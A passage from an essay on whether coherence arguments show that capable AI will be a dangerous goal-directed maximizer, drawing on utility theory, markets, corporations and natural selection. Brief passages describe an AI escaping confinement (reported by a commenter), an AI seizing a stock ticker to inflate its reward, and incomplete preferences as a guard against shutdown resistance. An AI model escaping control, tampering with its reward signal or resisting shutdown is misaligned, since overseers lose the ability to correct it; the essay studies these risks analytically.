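One could repair the argument by showing that any sufficiently intelligent system will become a utility maximizer. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky explains that someone with circular preferences between cities will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, illustrates the same problem with money. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge you a penny for each swap until you are back where you started with three pence less. According to the textbook, this simple version of the argument has a serious flaw. One difficulty is that you may refuse the first swap if you can see all three coming.

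Still, it is tempting to conclude that a very intelligent system would have consistent preferences, and therefore a utility function, and therefore a dangerous goal. In 2018, Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argued that the last step doesn't follow. For any system at all, define

U(history, action) = 1 if the system would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

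The system earns 1 at every step, and anything that behaves differently earns less, so the system perfectly maximizes U. A robot that only twitches at random is a utility maximizer in this sense. It won't acquire resources so that it can go on twitching, and if it breaks down and stops, that also maximizes its utility. The same method made a lectern count as wanting to stay put and made the choices of Allais's gamblers count as consistent. As Grace (2021) sums up the objection, not all behaviour is dangerous, so a kind of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour can't imply danger.

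Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, and he wasn't arguing that AI will be safe. But he thinks no theorem about rational choice can prove that people will build it, because that is a claim about people and training methods. Daniel Filan, who says he is worried about goal-directed AI, agreed with the main argument and valued the post for ruling out some arguments for worrying.

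The formula depends on letting utility attach to whole histories, including the system's own actions. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers the case where only the final state matters. A system that could move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is, behaves optimally only if no state is better than the one it starts in. Since this must hold for every starting state, all states must be equally good. If only the final state matters, then, being a utility maximizer does rule out some behaviour.

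A later commenter on Shah's post thinks training explains why an AI would care only about outcomes. If a system is graded on later results, training will penalize running in circles, and a system that valued running in circles for its own sake wouldn't survive. The commenter thinks this is why AIs were coherent enough to hack their way out of confinement in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Another reader replied that the argument is legitimate but adds the premise Shah said was missing.

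Grace argues more modestly in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that a system that already has goals, even weak and conflicting ones, has a reason to make itself more consistent, because it will then achieve more of its goals. Shah agreed that this makes sense for a system that has goals to begin with, though he didn't know how strong the effect would be. *There are no coherence theorems* is more sceptical, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility or else pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards.

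Self-correction can also fail. Grace imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences still run in a circle, because pears beat apples, apples beat bananas, and bananas are as good as oranges, which are now as good as pears.

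### Dangerous without being a maximizer

A better reply to Grace drops the assumption of strict maximization. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes that humans sabotage themselves but still control the Earth, and that the fate of gorillas depends on us. Another writer on coherence points out that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. The second premise could be that an AI will be dangerous if it is much more capable than humans and pursues a bad goal about as consistently as humans pursue their own goals. This removes the equivocation if the first premise is also a prediction of this kind of AI.

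Whether it does depends partly on what companies will build. Nate Soares replied to Grace that narrow systems that aren't optimizers can exist but won't matter, meaning that a few systems of the more dangerous kind could decide the outcome, however many harmless ones there are. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that her objections either have answers in existing work or disappear if the argument is changed slightly. AI companies also openly want systems that stay on course through long tasks, which counts against Grace's economic point.

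Recent research hasn't settled how far AI systems have moved in that direction. Hägele and colleagues found that inconsistent errors often make up a larger share of models' errors as the models reason for longer, which suggests that today's models are some way from strict maximizers. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines attempts to detect goals from a model's behaviour and internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, there may be no fact about exactly where a system falls in Grace's series. But we could still test whether it looks for new routes when we block the usual one, or acquires resources it wasn't given, and the revised argument depends on abilities like these.

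### How people come to want things

In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a different use for the human example: studying how people form their values within a lifetime. Our genes can't contain a description of a particular sister or son, but many people come to care deeply about their families. Somehow a learning process that starts with fairly crude rewards produces values that refer to particular people. People also don't simply want the reward itself. Most wouldn't press a button that gave them intense pleasure if it also killed someone they loved.

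Turner isn't satisfied with the explanation that humans are kind because evolution favoured kindness. That may explain why we have a learning process that tends to produce kindness, but not how the process works. He wants to know which rewards and childhood experiences are involved, and how they affect a person's later behaviour. He says he can explain only parts of this so far.

One critic doubted that the mechanisms would carry over to a powerful AI. Humans have roughly similar power, which gives them reasons to treat each other well, and they often treat animals badly. Someone who had always been able to destroy all opposition might not turn out kind. Defenders of the proposal answered that some people do care about animals, and that many parents love children who are entirely in their power. They also compared the problem to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep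 birds in the air also work for aeroplanes.

The comparison shows that a mechanism *can* work far beyond the scale at which we first find it. To know whether the mechanism behind human caring would, we need to understand it, and engineers understand lift far better than anyone understands how a person comes to love a child. One defender calculated that finding the most caring person in a thousand takes only about 10 bits of selection, and took this as a sign of how much room there is for improvement. But as with Yudkowsky's measure, the number of bits reflects how rare such a person is, not how hard it would be to build a machine that cares as much or whether the same traits would survive a large increase in power.

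Another critic imagined an AI that runs a company and receives its reward from the stock price. While the AI is weak, it makes the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker that reports the price. This resembles the thermostat with the faulty sensor, since "raise the company's value" and "raise the number on the ticker" fit the AI's earlier behaviour equally well. Turner and Pope's proposal is useful here because humans face a similar choice between a reward and the things that usually produce it, and many choose the things. If researchers could explain why, they would know better which training methods might lead an AI to do the same.

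## The market: order without a single set of preferences

A market combines the wants of many people who disagree, yet it produces a good deal of order. Nobody plans how much bread a city will eat, but on most days its bakeries make roughly the right amount. People therefore say that markets optimize, though it is hard to say what they optimize.

One answer is that markets produce the greatest total happiness. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, Hermann Heinrich Gossen argued in 1854 that the market yields a social optimum. Léon Walras attacked him for it, and Wilhelm Launhardt later accused Walras of making a similar claim. The claim fails because people influence a market only through what they can pay, so a hungry person with no money doesn't raise the price of bread.

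### How much each trader counts

Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved a more careful version. He showed that a market equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. Each person's weight is 1 divided by their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from a little more money. In equilibrium, everyone buys the best combination of goods they can afford, firms make as much profit as they can, and supply equals demand for every good that has a price. The proof assumes that nobody can influence prices alone, that extra units of a good add no more utility than earlier ones, and that firms gain no advantage from size.

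Suppose there are two traders and one unit each of two goods, x and y. The traders' utilities are

- A: 0.75 ln x + 0.25 ln y
- B: 0.25 ln x + 0.75 ln y

With these tastes, A always spends three-quarters of their wealth on x, and B spends a quarter. Each trader values extra wealth less the more they have, at a rate that makes their weight equal to their wealth.

Let p be the price of x in units of y. If A owns all of x and B all of y, A's wealth is p and B's is 1. Their spending on x must equal the value of the one unit available, so 0.75p + 0.25 = p, and the price is 1. If A also owns half of y, the equation becomes 0.75(p + 0.5) + 0.25 × 0.5 = p, and the price is 2.

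| | A owns x, B owns y | A owns x and half of y |
|---|---|---|
| Price of x | 1 | 2 |
| Weights of A and B | 1 and 1 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| A ends up with | 0.75 of x, 0.25 of y | 0.9375 of x, 0.625 of y |
| B ends up with | 0.25 of x, 0.75 of y | 0.0625 of x, 0.375 of y |

The first market maximizes the unweighted sum of the two utilities. The second gives A's utility five times the weight of B's, although their tastes have not changed. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the general point that the market gives the greatest weight to those with the least need.

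Negishi's proof shows where the weights come from. Any starting weights determine an allocation that maximizes the weighted sum, and prices that go with it. If someone's share costs less at those prices than they can afford, their weight goes up, and if it costs more, their weight goes down. With equal weights in the second market, A's share would cost 1, but A owns goods worth 1.5, so A's weight has to rise. Each share costs what its owner can pay only when the weights are 5 to 1.

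Negishi's result rules out some allocations, even though we choose the weights to fit the equilibrium. If A and B each held half of both goods, no weights would fit, because both would gain by trading. No such trades remain at an equilibrium. The result is therefore more informative than saying that a brick maximizes some objective, which we could say whatever the brick did. But it doesn't give us an objective for the market that is independent of who owns what.

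### When total demand contradicts itself

Economists sometimes treat a whole market as if it were one large shopper, called a representative agent. This is already difficult with A and B, because their market can settle at a price of either 1 or 2 with the same goods and the same tastes. There is only one price at which a single person with tastes like theirs, who owned a unit of each good, would be content to keep both.

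In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the difficulty remains even when ownership stays fixed. Even if every trader has orderly tastes, their total demand can respond to prices in almost any way. Only a few restrictions apply. For example, doubling all prices leaves demand unchanged, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell.

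This can happen because a higher price gives everyone a reason to buy less of the good but also makes the good's owners richer. Suppose C owns the one unit of x and always wants three parts of x to one of y, while D owns the one unit of y and wants the reverse. At a price of 1 unit of y for each unit of x, C wants 0.75 of x and D wants 0.25, which is exactly what is available. At a price of 2, C wants about 0.86 and D wants 0.20, so the higher price has raised total demand for x to about 1.06 units.

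Together, C and D now want 1.06 of x and 0.89 of y. They could have bought this for 1.94 at the old price, when they had 2 to spend, but they chose one unit of each instead. At the new price they can still afford one unit of each, but they no longer choose it. These choices would be inconsistent if a single shopper had made them, even though C and D are each consistent.

In C and D's market, the outcome at a price of 1 maximizes the sum of their utilities. But if the price of x rises to 2 and traders bid up whatever is scarce, the price will keep rising. A and B's market returns to its equilibrium price after such a disturbance, but if somebody gives A half of y, it settles at a new price, much as Flint's satellite stays in a new orbit. Under the convergence definition, whether a market is an optimizing system therefore depends on what its traders own and want, and on which disturbances we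 consider.

### Solving in one step

One reader of Flint's essay thought his definition leaves out a whole class of optimizers because it requires a before and an after. The reader had in mind a program that solves for its answer directly, like the one that finds the square root of two by algebra, and thought real markets do something similar. We did find the price in A and B's market by solving one equation, without asking how the traders would discover it.

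Flint called this case fascinating, but asked why a definition of optimization shouldn't involve time. He wondered whether the only problem was that it's inelegant if we can't tell from a single moment whether a system is optimizing.

Another reader tried to fit the program into the definition by looking at the memory that will hold its answer. This memory may contain any number before the program runs and contains the right one afterwards, so the target is smaller than the basin. The first reader objected that every program that reliably outputs something would then be an optimizer, and the second accepted this. The first still thought the solver was an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program, and wanted a definition that captured that sense.

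I think the comparison with markets is less of a problem for Flint than the program itself.

The equation gives the point where trading could settle, but actual traders haggle, wait and change their prices, so we can ask whether a real market recovers after a disturbance.

Under the search definition, the market as a whole isn't an optimizer. Many traders search for good deals, but nobody compares allocations by the weighted sum, and the ratio of 5 to 1 isn't written down anywhere. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* calls a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares the offers people bring, but somebody has to think of those offers first.

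### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the world's financial markets don't have a utility function. Yet markets are famously hard to exploit, and arguments about coherence seem to imply that anything hard to exploit maximizes a utility function.

He begins with somebody who keeps whichever pizza they have, pepperoni or mushroom, and won't swap it for the other. This person's preferences are incomplete. They aren't indifferent, because an indifferent person would swap back and forth for free. Their preferences aren't circular either, so nobody can charge them for a series of trades that ends with the pizza they started with.

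A committee that needs unanimous agreement behaves the same way. If one member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms, both will approve adding either topping to a plain pizza, but one member will veto swapping one topping for the other. Wentworth's more general result is that if there are finitely many options and no circular preferences, some committee of utility maximizers with vetoes reproduces the preferences exactly.

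He then applies this to markets, where the distribution of wealth is a hidden state that affects which trades the traders will accept. Suppose an outsider offers A and B a small amount of y for x, at 1.5 units of y per unit of x. Under the first pattern of ownership, they value a unit of x at 1 unit of y, so they accept, but under the second they value it at 2 and refuse. Trading can change who is rich, so the market's choices depend on its history. The traders also never agree to move from one distribution of wealth to another, because whoever would lose vetoes the change. A market can therefore be impossible to exploit without having a utility function.

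Nate Soares gives another example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, in which a market's response to the same trade differs even though prices are the same. Alice gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms, Bob does the reverse, and a mushroom costs 3 peppers. The holdings in the dialogue don't fit this price because of an error in a derivative, but the example works with the corrected holdings used here. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she will accept 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he will want more than 90,000 peppers for the same 10,000 mushrooms.

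Soares replies that this only shows we are looking at the wrong outcomes. A market could have consistent preferences about who gets what, even if it has none about total peppers and mushrooms. Wentworth answers that it would still miss certain gains. For example, one offer might take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, while another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob with as many mushrooms as before.

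Soares thinks that sufficiently clever traders would get those peppers by accepting both offers, with Alice giving Bob one of her two extra peppers. Wentworth came to agree about highly intelligent traders but was less sure about weaker ones. He pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus can't reason their way into side deals over energy.

### A contract to remove the vetoes

Wentworth and David Lorell develop Soares's objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine sharing a pizza and receiving random offers to replace it. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both would trade mushroom for pepperoni, but Wentworth would veto trading mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell would veto trading anchovy for pepperoni.

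So they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. On balance, they should end up with less mushroom and more pepperoni, which suits both of them.

The contract can be unfair if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose that without vetoes they would move from mushroom to anchovy on 10 nights in 100, and from anchovy to pepperoni on 40. David would get anchovy on 30 fewer nights. They can fix this with a lottery in which David gives up his veto with probability 1 in 4, so that each move happens on about 10 nights. The expected number of anchovy nights then stays the same, and about 10 mushroom nights become pepperoni nights.

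Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar lottery is available whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If no such trio exists, we can treat unranked options as ties and write down a utility function for the group. They conclude that groups have an incentive to keep signing contracts until they act like a single utility maximizer.

Wentworth and Lorell admit several gaps in their argument. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely. John and David also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, since they never accept a worse pizza in the hope of exchanging it for a better one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest fixes for both problems but don't fully work them out.

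The argument matters for AI because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI that doesn't resist being shut down. If such an AI has an incentive to complete its preferences, the safeguard might not last. Thornley, who also wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, objected in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted rule that rejects any option that is worse by any member's standards. He agrees that this rule leads to avoidable losses but says other rules may not. For instance, the committee could swap freely between unranked pizzas as long as it never ends up with one worse than a pizza it gave up.

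Most economists say that real markets have no representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell use the conclusion to challenge this view, arguing that if it is right, somebody should be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts for a fee. This is a good challenge, but finding the other party, agreeing on the odds and enforcing the deal may cost more than the deal would gain. Even a perfect contract wouldn't give the market an objective independent of ownership. If A and B agreed to fix their weights permanently, B would insist on a much better deal under the first pattern of ownership than under the second.

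### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some people think the corporations that trade in markets can teach us what superintelligent AI would be like. Corporations reason about the world, pursue profit, and do many things that no individual could. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* adds that many organizations try to make themselves more intelligent, for example by hiring analysts and using analytic software.

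In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, describes three conclusions people draw from comparing AI to corporations. Some conclude that corporations are a threat and need much tighter control. Others think corporations have made us rich with fairly minor side effects, so there is little reason to fear AI. A third group hopes to learn how to control AI from the way we control corporations. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is closest to the second view. It calls corporations sociopaths but also a great force for good, and predicts that the arrival of sentient machines will be much less of a nightmare than films suggest.

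The best-known reply is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material. It accepts that corporations are far better than individuals at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In chess, Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd cooperating over the internet.

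Miles uses a model to explain why adding people helps so little with strategy. Each person suggests an idea, and the group uses the best one. The quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Miles reports that the best of a hundred ideas scores about 125 on average, and the best of a thousand about 135. These figures fit a standard deviation of about 10. With 20, they should be about 150 and 165. Either way, going from a hundred people to a thousand adds only 10 or 15 points.

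The model also overestimates corporations, because it assumes that people's ideas are independent and that the group always recognizes the best one. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator thought was a mistake, but the move more or less won the game. A committee of Go experts would probably have rejected that move if somebody had suggested it.

A corporation also can't react faster than the people in it, and usually reacts more slowly, even though it can do a huge amount of thinking in a week. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control corporations at all.

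Corporations also coordinate badly. Arbital points out that an executive may pass up profits for fear of going to prison, and that employees won't do just anything to save their company. Even a tobacco company's staff would object to a plan that killed them. Software could run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, but Branwen observes that a successful firm can't reliably copy itself.

The reassuring version of the argument says that corporations are superintelligent and we have kept them under control, so we can expect to control superintelligent AI too. It uses "superintelligent" in more than one sense. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* separates these senses using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves even that term for something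 much more powerful than any existing group. The worry about AI is mostly about speed and quality superintelligence, which corporations lack. The alarming version has the same flaw, since the harm that corporations do is weak evidence about a system that thinks faster and better than any of their employees.

The comparison could still be useful for narrower questions, such as what happens when an organization rewards people according to a measure that only roughly matches its goals. It becomes less reassuring if corporations hand more of their decisions to AI, because slow meetings and employees with consciences restrain a corporation only while people do the work. Miles deliberately leaves this case out.

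## Natural selection: whether it optimizes anything

Natural selection, like a market, produces order that nobody planned. It operates wherever individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. Over many generations it has produced eyes and wings so effective that biologists often describe them as if an engineer had designed them.

Hubinger and colleagues write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms by their inclusive genetic fitness. An organism's inclusive fitness is its success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are. Selection sometimes increases fitness, but population geneticists have known for decades that it can also reduce a population's average fitness. If inclusive fitness is the objective, one would expect selection to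 increase it, or at least to increase fitness in some sense.

### Selection as hill-climbing

Take a population of microbes that reproduce by copying themselves. A microbe's fitness is the average number of descendants it has in the next generation. Type A has a fitness of 1.1, type B has a fitness of 1.0, and 10 per cent of the population is type A. The mean fitness is

0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.01

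In the next generation, A's share is 0.11 ÷ 1.01, or about 10.9 per cent, and the mean fitness rises by 0.00089 to about 1.0109.

We can get the same number from the variance, which measures how much the microbes differ in fitness. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009, and dividing it by the mean of 1.01 gives 0.00089. A variance can't be negative, so selection never lowers the mean fitness of this population. A outnumbers B after 24 generations and makes up more than 99 per cent of the population after 72. The mean levels off just below 1.1 as the variance approaches zero.

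In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured this process as climbing a hill. Each point on the ground stands for a possible mix of genes, and its height is the mean fitness of a population with that mix. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak, though perhaps not the highest one. In *Fitness maximization*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that this picture combines the idea that populations move uphill with the idea that they come to rest only at peaks. Both ideas are true of the microbes and of some simple models of sexual species, in which one gene affects survival, mating is random, and the fitness of each genotype stays fixed. If we drop any of these assumptions, neither idea is guaranteed.

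### Selection going downhill

Biologists use a game called Hawk–Dove to study animals that compete over food or territory. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2 units of fitness. Two doves settle peacefully and get 1 each on average. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses 4 units, so each gets (2 − 4) ÷ 2 = −1 on average.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
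|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

In a population of doves, everyone gets 1. If a mutation produces a hawk, it meets almost nothing but doves and gets nearly 2, so hawks spread. As they do, they increasingly meet each other. When a fraction h of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

- hawk: −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h
- dove: 1 − h

The two payoffs are equal when h is one half, and both types then get 0.5. This mix is stable because hawks do worse than doves when h is above one half and better when it is below. The population's mean payoff is 1 − 2h², so it falls from 1 to 0.5 as h rises from 0 to one half.

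Selection alone caused the fall in mean payoff. As with the microbes, the type with more offspring became more common at every step. But unlike a microbe's fitness, a hawk's fitness depends on how many other hawks there are. If the population had started with only hawks, the mean payoff would have risen from −1 to the same 0.5.

Birch reports that this kind of selection, which biologists call frequency-dependent, rarely leaves a population at a peak. In a 1967 model, a population settles at a *minimum* of mean fitness. Even with fixed fitnesses, a population may not reach a peak. In 1964, the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model of a sexual species with two relevant genes in which mean fitness declines and the population settles far from any peak. Sex breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm a child who inherits it with different ones.

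### The lizards' throats

The microbes and the hawks and doves both settle into a stable state. The usual example of a population that doesn't is the side-blotched lizard in California, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) describes three mating strategies that go with these colours. Orange males overpower blue ones and hold large territories with many females. Yellow males hold no territory but sneak into those of others, which works well against orange males because their territories are so large to watch. Blue males guard their mates closely, which keeps the yellow ones out.

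Orange therefore beats blue, blue beats yellow and yellow beats orange. According to Infobae's *Este diminuto reptil juega a piedra, papel o tijera* (2026), the biologist Barry Sinervo found that the most common males were orange for a year or two, then yellow, then blue, then orange again.

If such a cycle repeats exactly, there is no fixed measure of populations that selection always increases. A population of mostly yellow males would have to score higher than one of mostly orange males, a mostly blue one higher still, and a mostly orange one higher than that, so the orange population would score higher than itself. For the same reason, no assignment of utilities to cities can represent circular preferences between them.

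The real lizards may not cycle forever, however. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) analysed 25 years of counts from a natural population and 14 years from three populations they had started with different colour mixes. They estimated how well each colour does against the others. The estimates confirmed the cycle, but each colour also did worst against itself, so a colour that becomes very common gives the others an advantage. In the resulting model, the population tends strongly towards a stable mix of all three colours. The model also reproduces the four-to-five-year swings in the field data, which the researchers attribute to frequency-dependent selection. The weather synchronised the swings in the four populations within ten generations.

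These estimates assume that three versions of one gene produce the three colours, and newer evidence contradicts this. Corl and colleagues compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found that they differ at a single stretch of DNA, which has an orange and a blue version. Yellow males have no version of their own. Most carry the blue one, and the researchers think that a male with the blue version turns yellow if he can't get a territory. Part of what looks like selection among three types may therefore be individual lizards adjusting to their circumstances. The researchers' simulations suggest that two versions plus this flexibility preserve all three colours better than three versions would.

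### What Fisher's theorem guarantees

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which states that the rate of increase in mean fitness due to changes in gene frequency equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. Additive variance is the variance obtained by adding up the average effect of each gene. Because a variance is never negative, many people took the theorem to mean that selection always raises mean fitness, which seems to contradict the hawk-dove example.

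According to the modern reading, which goes back to a 1972 paper by George Price, the theorem is correct but covers only part of the change in mean fitness. That part is the change that would result if gene frequencies changed while each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same.

We can calculate both parts for the hawks. Suppose each animal's fitness is 5 plus its payoff, and 10 per cent of the population are hawks. Hawks then have a fitness of 6.7, doves have 5.9, and the mean is 5.98. After one generation, about 11.2 per cent of the population are hawks.

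- If hawks and doves kept their old fitnesses, the mean would rise by 0.0096. This equals the variance, 0.0576, divided by 5.98.
- But more hawks make life worse for everyone, which lowers the mean by 0.0147.
- The total change is a fall of 0.0051.

Birch compares natural selection to someone who pushes a population uphill with one hand and reshapes the hill with the other, although he warns that the metaphor may mislead. Depending on the details, the population's mean fitness can rise, fall or stay the same. Fisher's theorem covers only the push uphill, and Fisher never considered it a maximization principle.

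### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

Biologists who study behaviour have a different reason for saying that selection maximizes fitness. They find it useful to work out what an animal would do if it were trying to maximize its own fitness, and to assume that it acts that way. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, separates this assumption from the idea that nature itself acts as a maximizer. The philosopher Samir Okasha also distinguishes treating organisms as agents from treating selection as one.

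Individual animals can act as fitness-maximizers without the population's average fitness being maximized, and the reverse is also possible. At the stable mix of hawks and doves, no animal would do better by switching, so each behaves as a sensible fitness-maximizer would in its situation. But the average payoff is half what it would be if every animal were a dove.

Sickle-cell anaemia shows the reverse. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have an advantage because they resist malaria, while people with two copies become seriously ill. Suppose, for illustration, that fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. Selection then moves the variant's frequency to one in nine. About 79 per cent of people have no copies, 20 per cent have one and 1 per cent have two. Mean fitness is 0.911, and any change in the variant's frequency would lower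 it. Selection has maximized mean fitness, even though about 80 per cent of people don't have the single copy that gives the highest fitness.

Birch also distinguishes where a population comes to rest from which way it moves before then. Either can be described in terms of the population's mean fitness or the fitness of individuals, which gives four possible principles. He argues that none of the four implies any of the others. For example, populations at rest could consist of well-adapted organisms even if populations don't reliably move towards such a state.

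Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" is an attempt to rescue the principle about individuals at rest. In this theory, an evolving population makes temporary stops that depend on genetic details, such as the stop in the sickle-cell example. Sooner or later a mutation may allow it to move on, for instance by giving resistance to malaria without sickle-cell disease. The final stop is a state in which each organism's traits are the best response to the traits of the others. Birch accepts this as a claim about the very long run, but it doesn't show that populations usually reach the final stop, and they may not if helpful mutations are rare or the environment changes first.

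The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to show that selection optimizes without relying on mutation. His Formal Darwinism project proves links between changes in gene frequency and organisms having the best trait from a given set. The proofs depend on his definition of a population at rest, which requires that no gene is expected to change in frequency and that selection favours no available trait over another. The sickle-cell population doesn't meet this definition because selection still favours resistance to malaria, even though the gene frequencies have stopped changing.

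Oddly, a population in which everybody has exactly one copy of the sickle-cell gene qualifies, even though a quarter of the children will have no copies and a quarter will have two. With the fitnesses above, mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.775 in one generation. Grafen concedes that his links seem somewhat evasive in such cases. Birch concludes that the links are sound but don't settle whether selection tends to bring populations to rest in Grafen's sense.

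Inclusive fitness, the objective that Hubinger and colleagues mention, has its own problems. Much of its appeal comes from Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for helping relatives spreads if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related. For example, a gene for giving up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more would spread, because ½ × 3 is greater than 1. As Paternotte explains, this form of the rule requires that costs and benefits simply add up, and Grafen's result about inclusive fitness has the same restriction. Other researchers have shown that several different quantities can qualify as what individuals seem to maximize.

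Birch's longer article, *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015), concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Formal Darwinism establishes a biologically significant maximization principle. He thinks it may be more promising to look for principles that hold under certain conditions, and then show that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. He thinks biologists can keep assuming that animals maximize fitness, since the assumption has suggested many good hypotheses, but that they should test each hypothesis against the genetics of the trait.

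Much of this work is about organisms, whereas the claim that evolution is a base optimizer is about selection. An eye well suited to seeing is good evidence that selection can improve eyes, but much weaker evidence that selection as a whole has one objective that it always increases.

### A step that selection shares with learning algorithms

Some recent papers connect selection to the methods that engineers use to train neural networks. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that one formula covers natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms:

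Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The left side is the change in some trait or parameter, averaged over the population if there is one. The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to the trait. The metric, M, rescales the step, and in a population it is the amount of variation in the trait. The bias, b, covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier training steps. The last term, ξ, is noise.

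The formula works for the microbes. Suppose type A has a trait value of 1 and type B has 0, so the average value is A's share of the population, 0.1. Dividing each type's fitness by the mean gives a relative fitness of 1.089 for A and 0.990 for B. The slope is the difference, 0.099, and the variation is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Multiplying them gives 0.0089, which is how much A's share rises. The program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a number to get its next step, but the programmer chose that number, 0.001.

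The resemblance applies to single steps. Frank derives the formula from the Price equation, which starts from the definition of a change in an average, and he defines fitness by whatever change in frequency actually happened. If lightning kills most of the A microbes, A has a low fitness in that generation and the equation still holds. He calls the formula a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It therefore applies equally well to hawks that lower the average payoff, and it can't show whether selection maximizes anything over many generations.

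In the published version of his paper, Frank also contrasts natural selection with most learning algorithms, which start with a measure of performance and calculate the next state from it. In nature, the frequencies of types change by a rule that nobody has written down. Frank suggests that selection in effect infers something about this rule, since the types that become common are those that did well under it.

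Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, considers Frank's law useful for classifying algorithms but objects that it doesn't identify which of them an evolving population could carry out. Grimmer derives algorithms from a model of a population that reproduces asexually, and finds that standard gradient descent faithfully simulates evolution if one adds the right kind of noise to represent chance changes in small populations. Adam, a popular training method, has the general form of selection described by Frank's law, but an evolving population couldn't carry it out unless its momentum term were changed.

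A large population of slightly different individuals follows a slope, as gradient descent does. Grimmer's work thus undermines a common objection to comparing evolution with neural network training, that evolution searches at random. But Grimmer's model lets the fitness function change from one generation to the next, so a population can move toward higher fitness at every step and still become less fit. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) makes the stronger claim that evolution optimizes a fitness function just as learning algorithms optimize a loss function, the measure of error in training. This claim fits the microbes well but fits the hawks and doves badly, because selection among them doesn't optimize a fixed function of the population's makeup, or at least not mean fitness.

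### Fowler and Byrnes on the search definition

Stephen Fowler, who writes about AI safety, argued in a draft post that evolution doesn't fit the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, although the paper treats evolution as an optimizer. He gave three reasons and called the first one weak.

First, no separate system does the optimizing. A person who designs a bottle cap is separate from the cap, but evolution is just the change in gene frequencies over time. Someone could reply that the system optimizes itself, but they would have to say whether the system is the environment, all living things or all the matter on the Earth's surface.

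Second, nothing in nature specifies fitness as the objective the way training code specifies a neural network's loss function.

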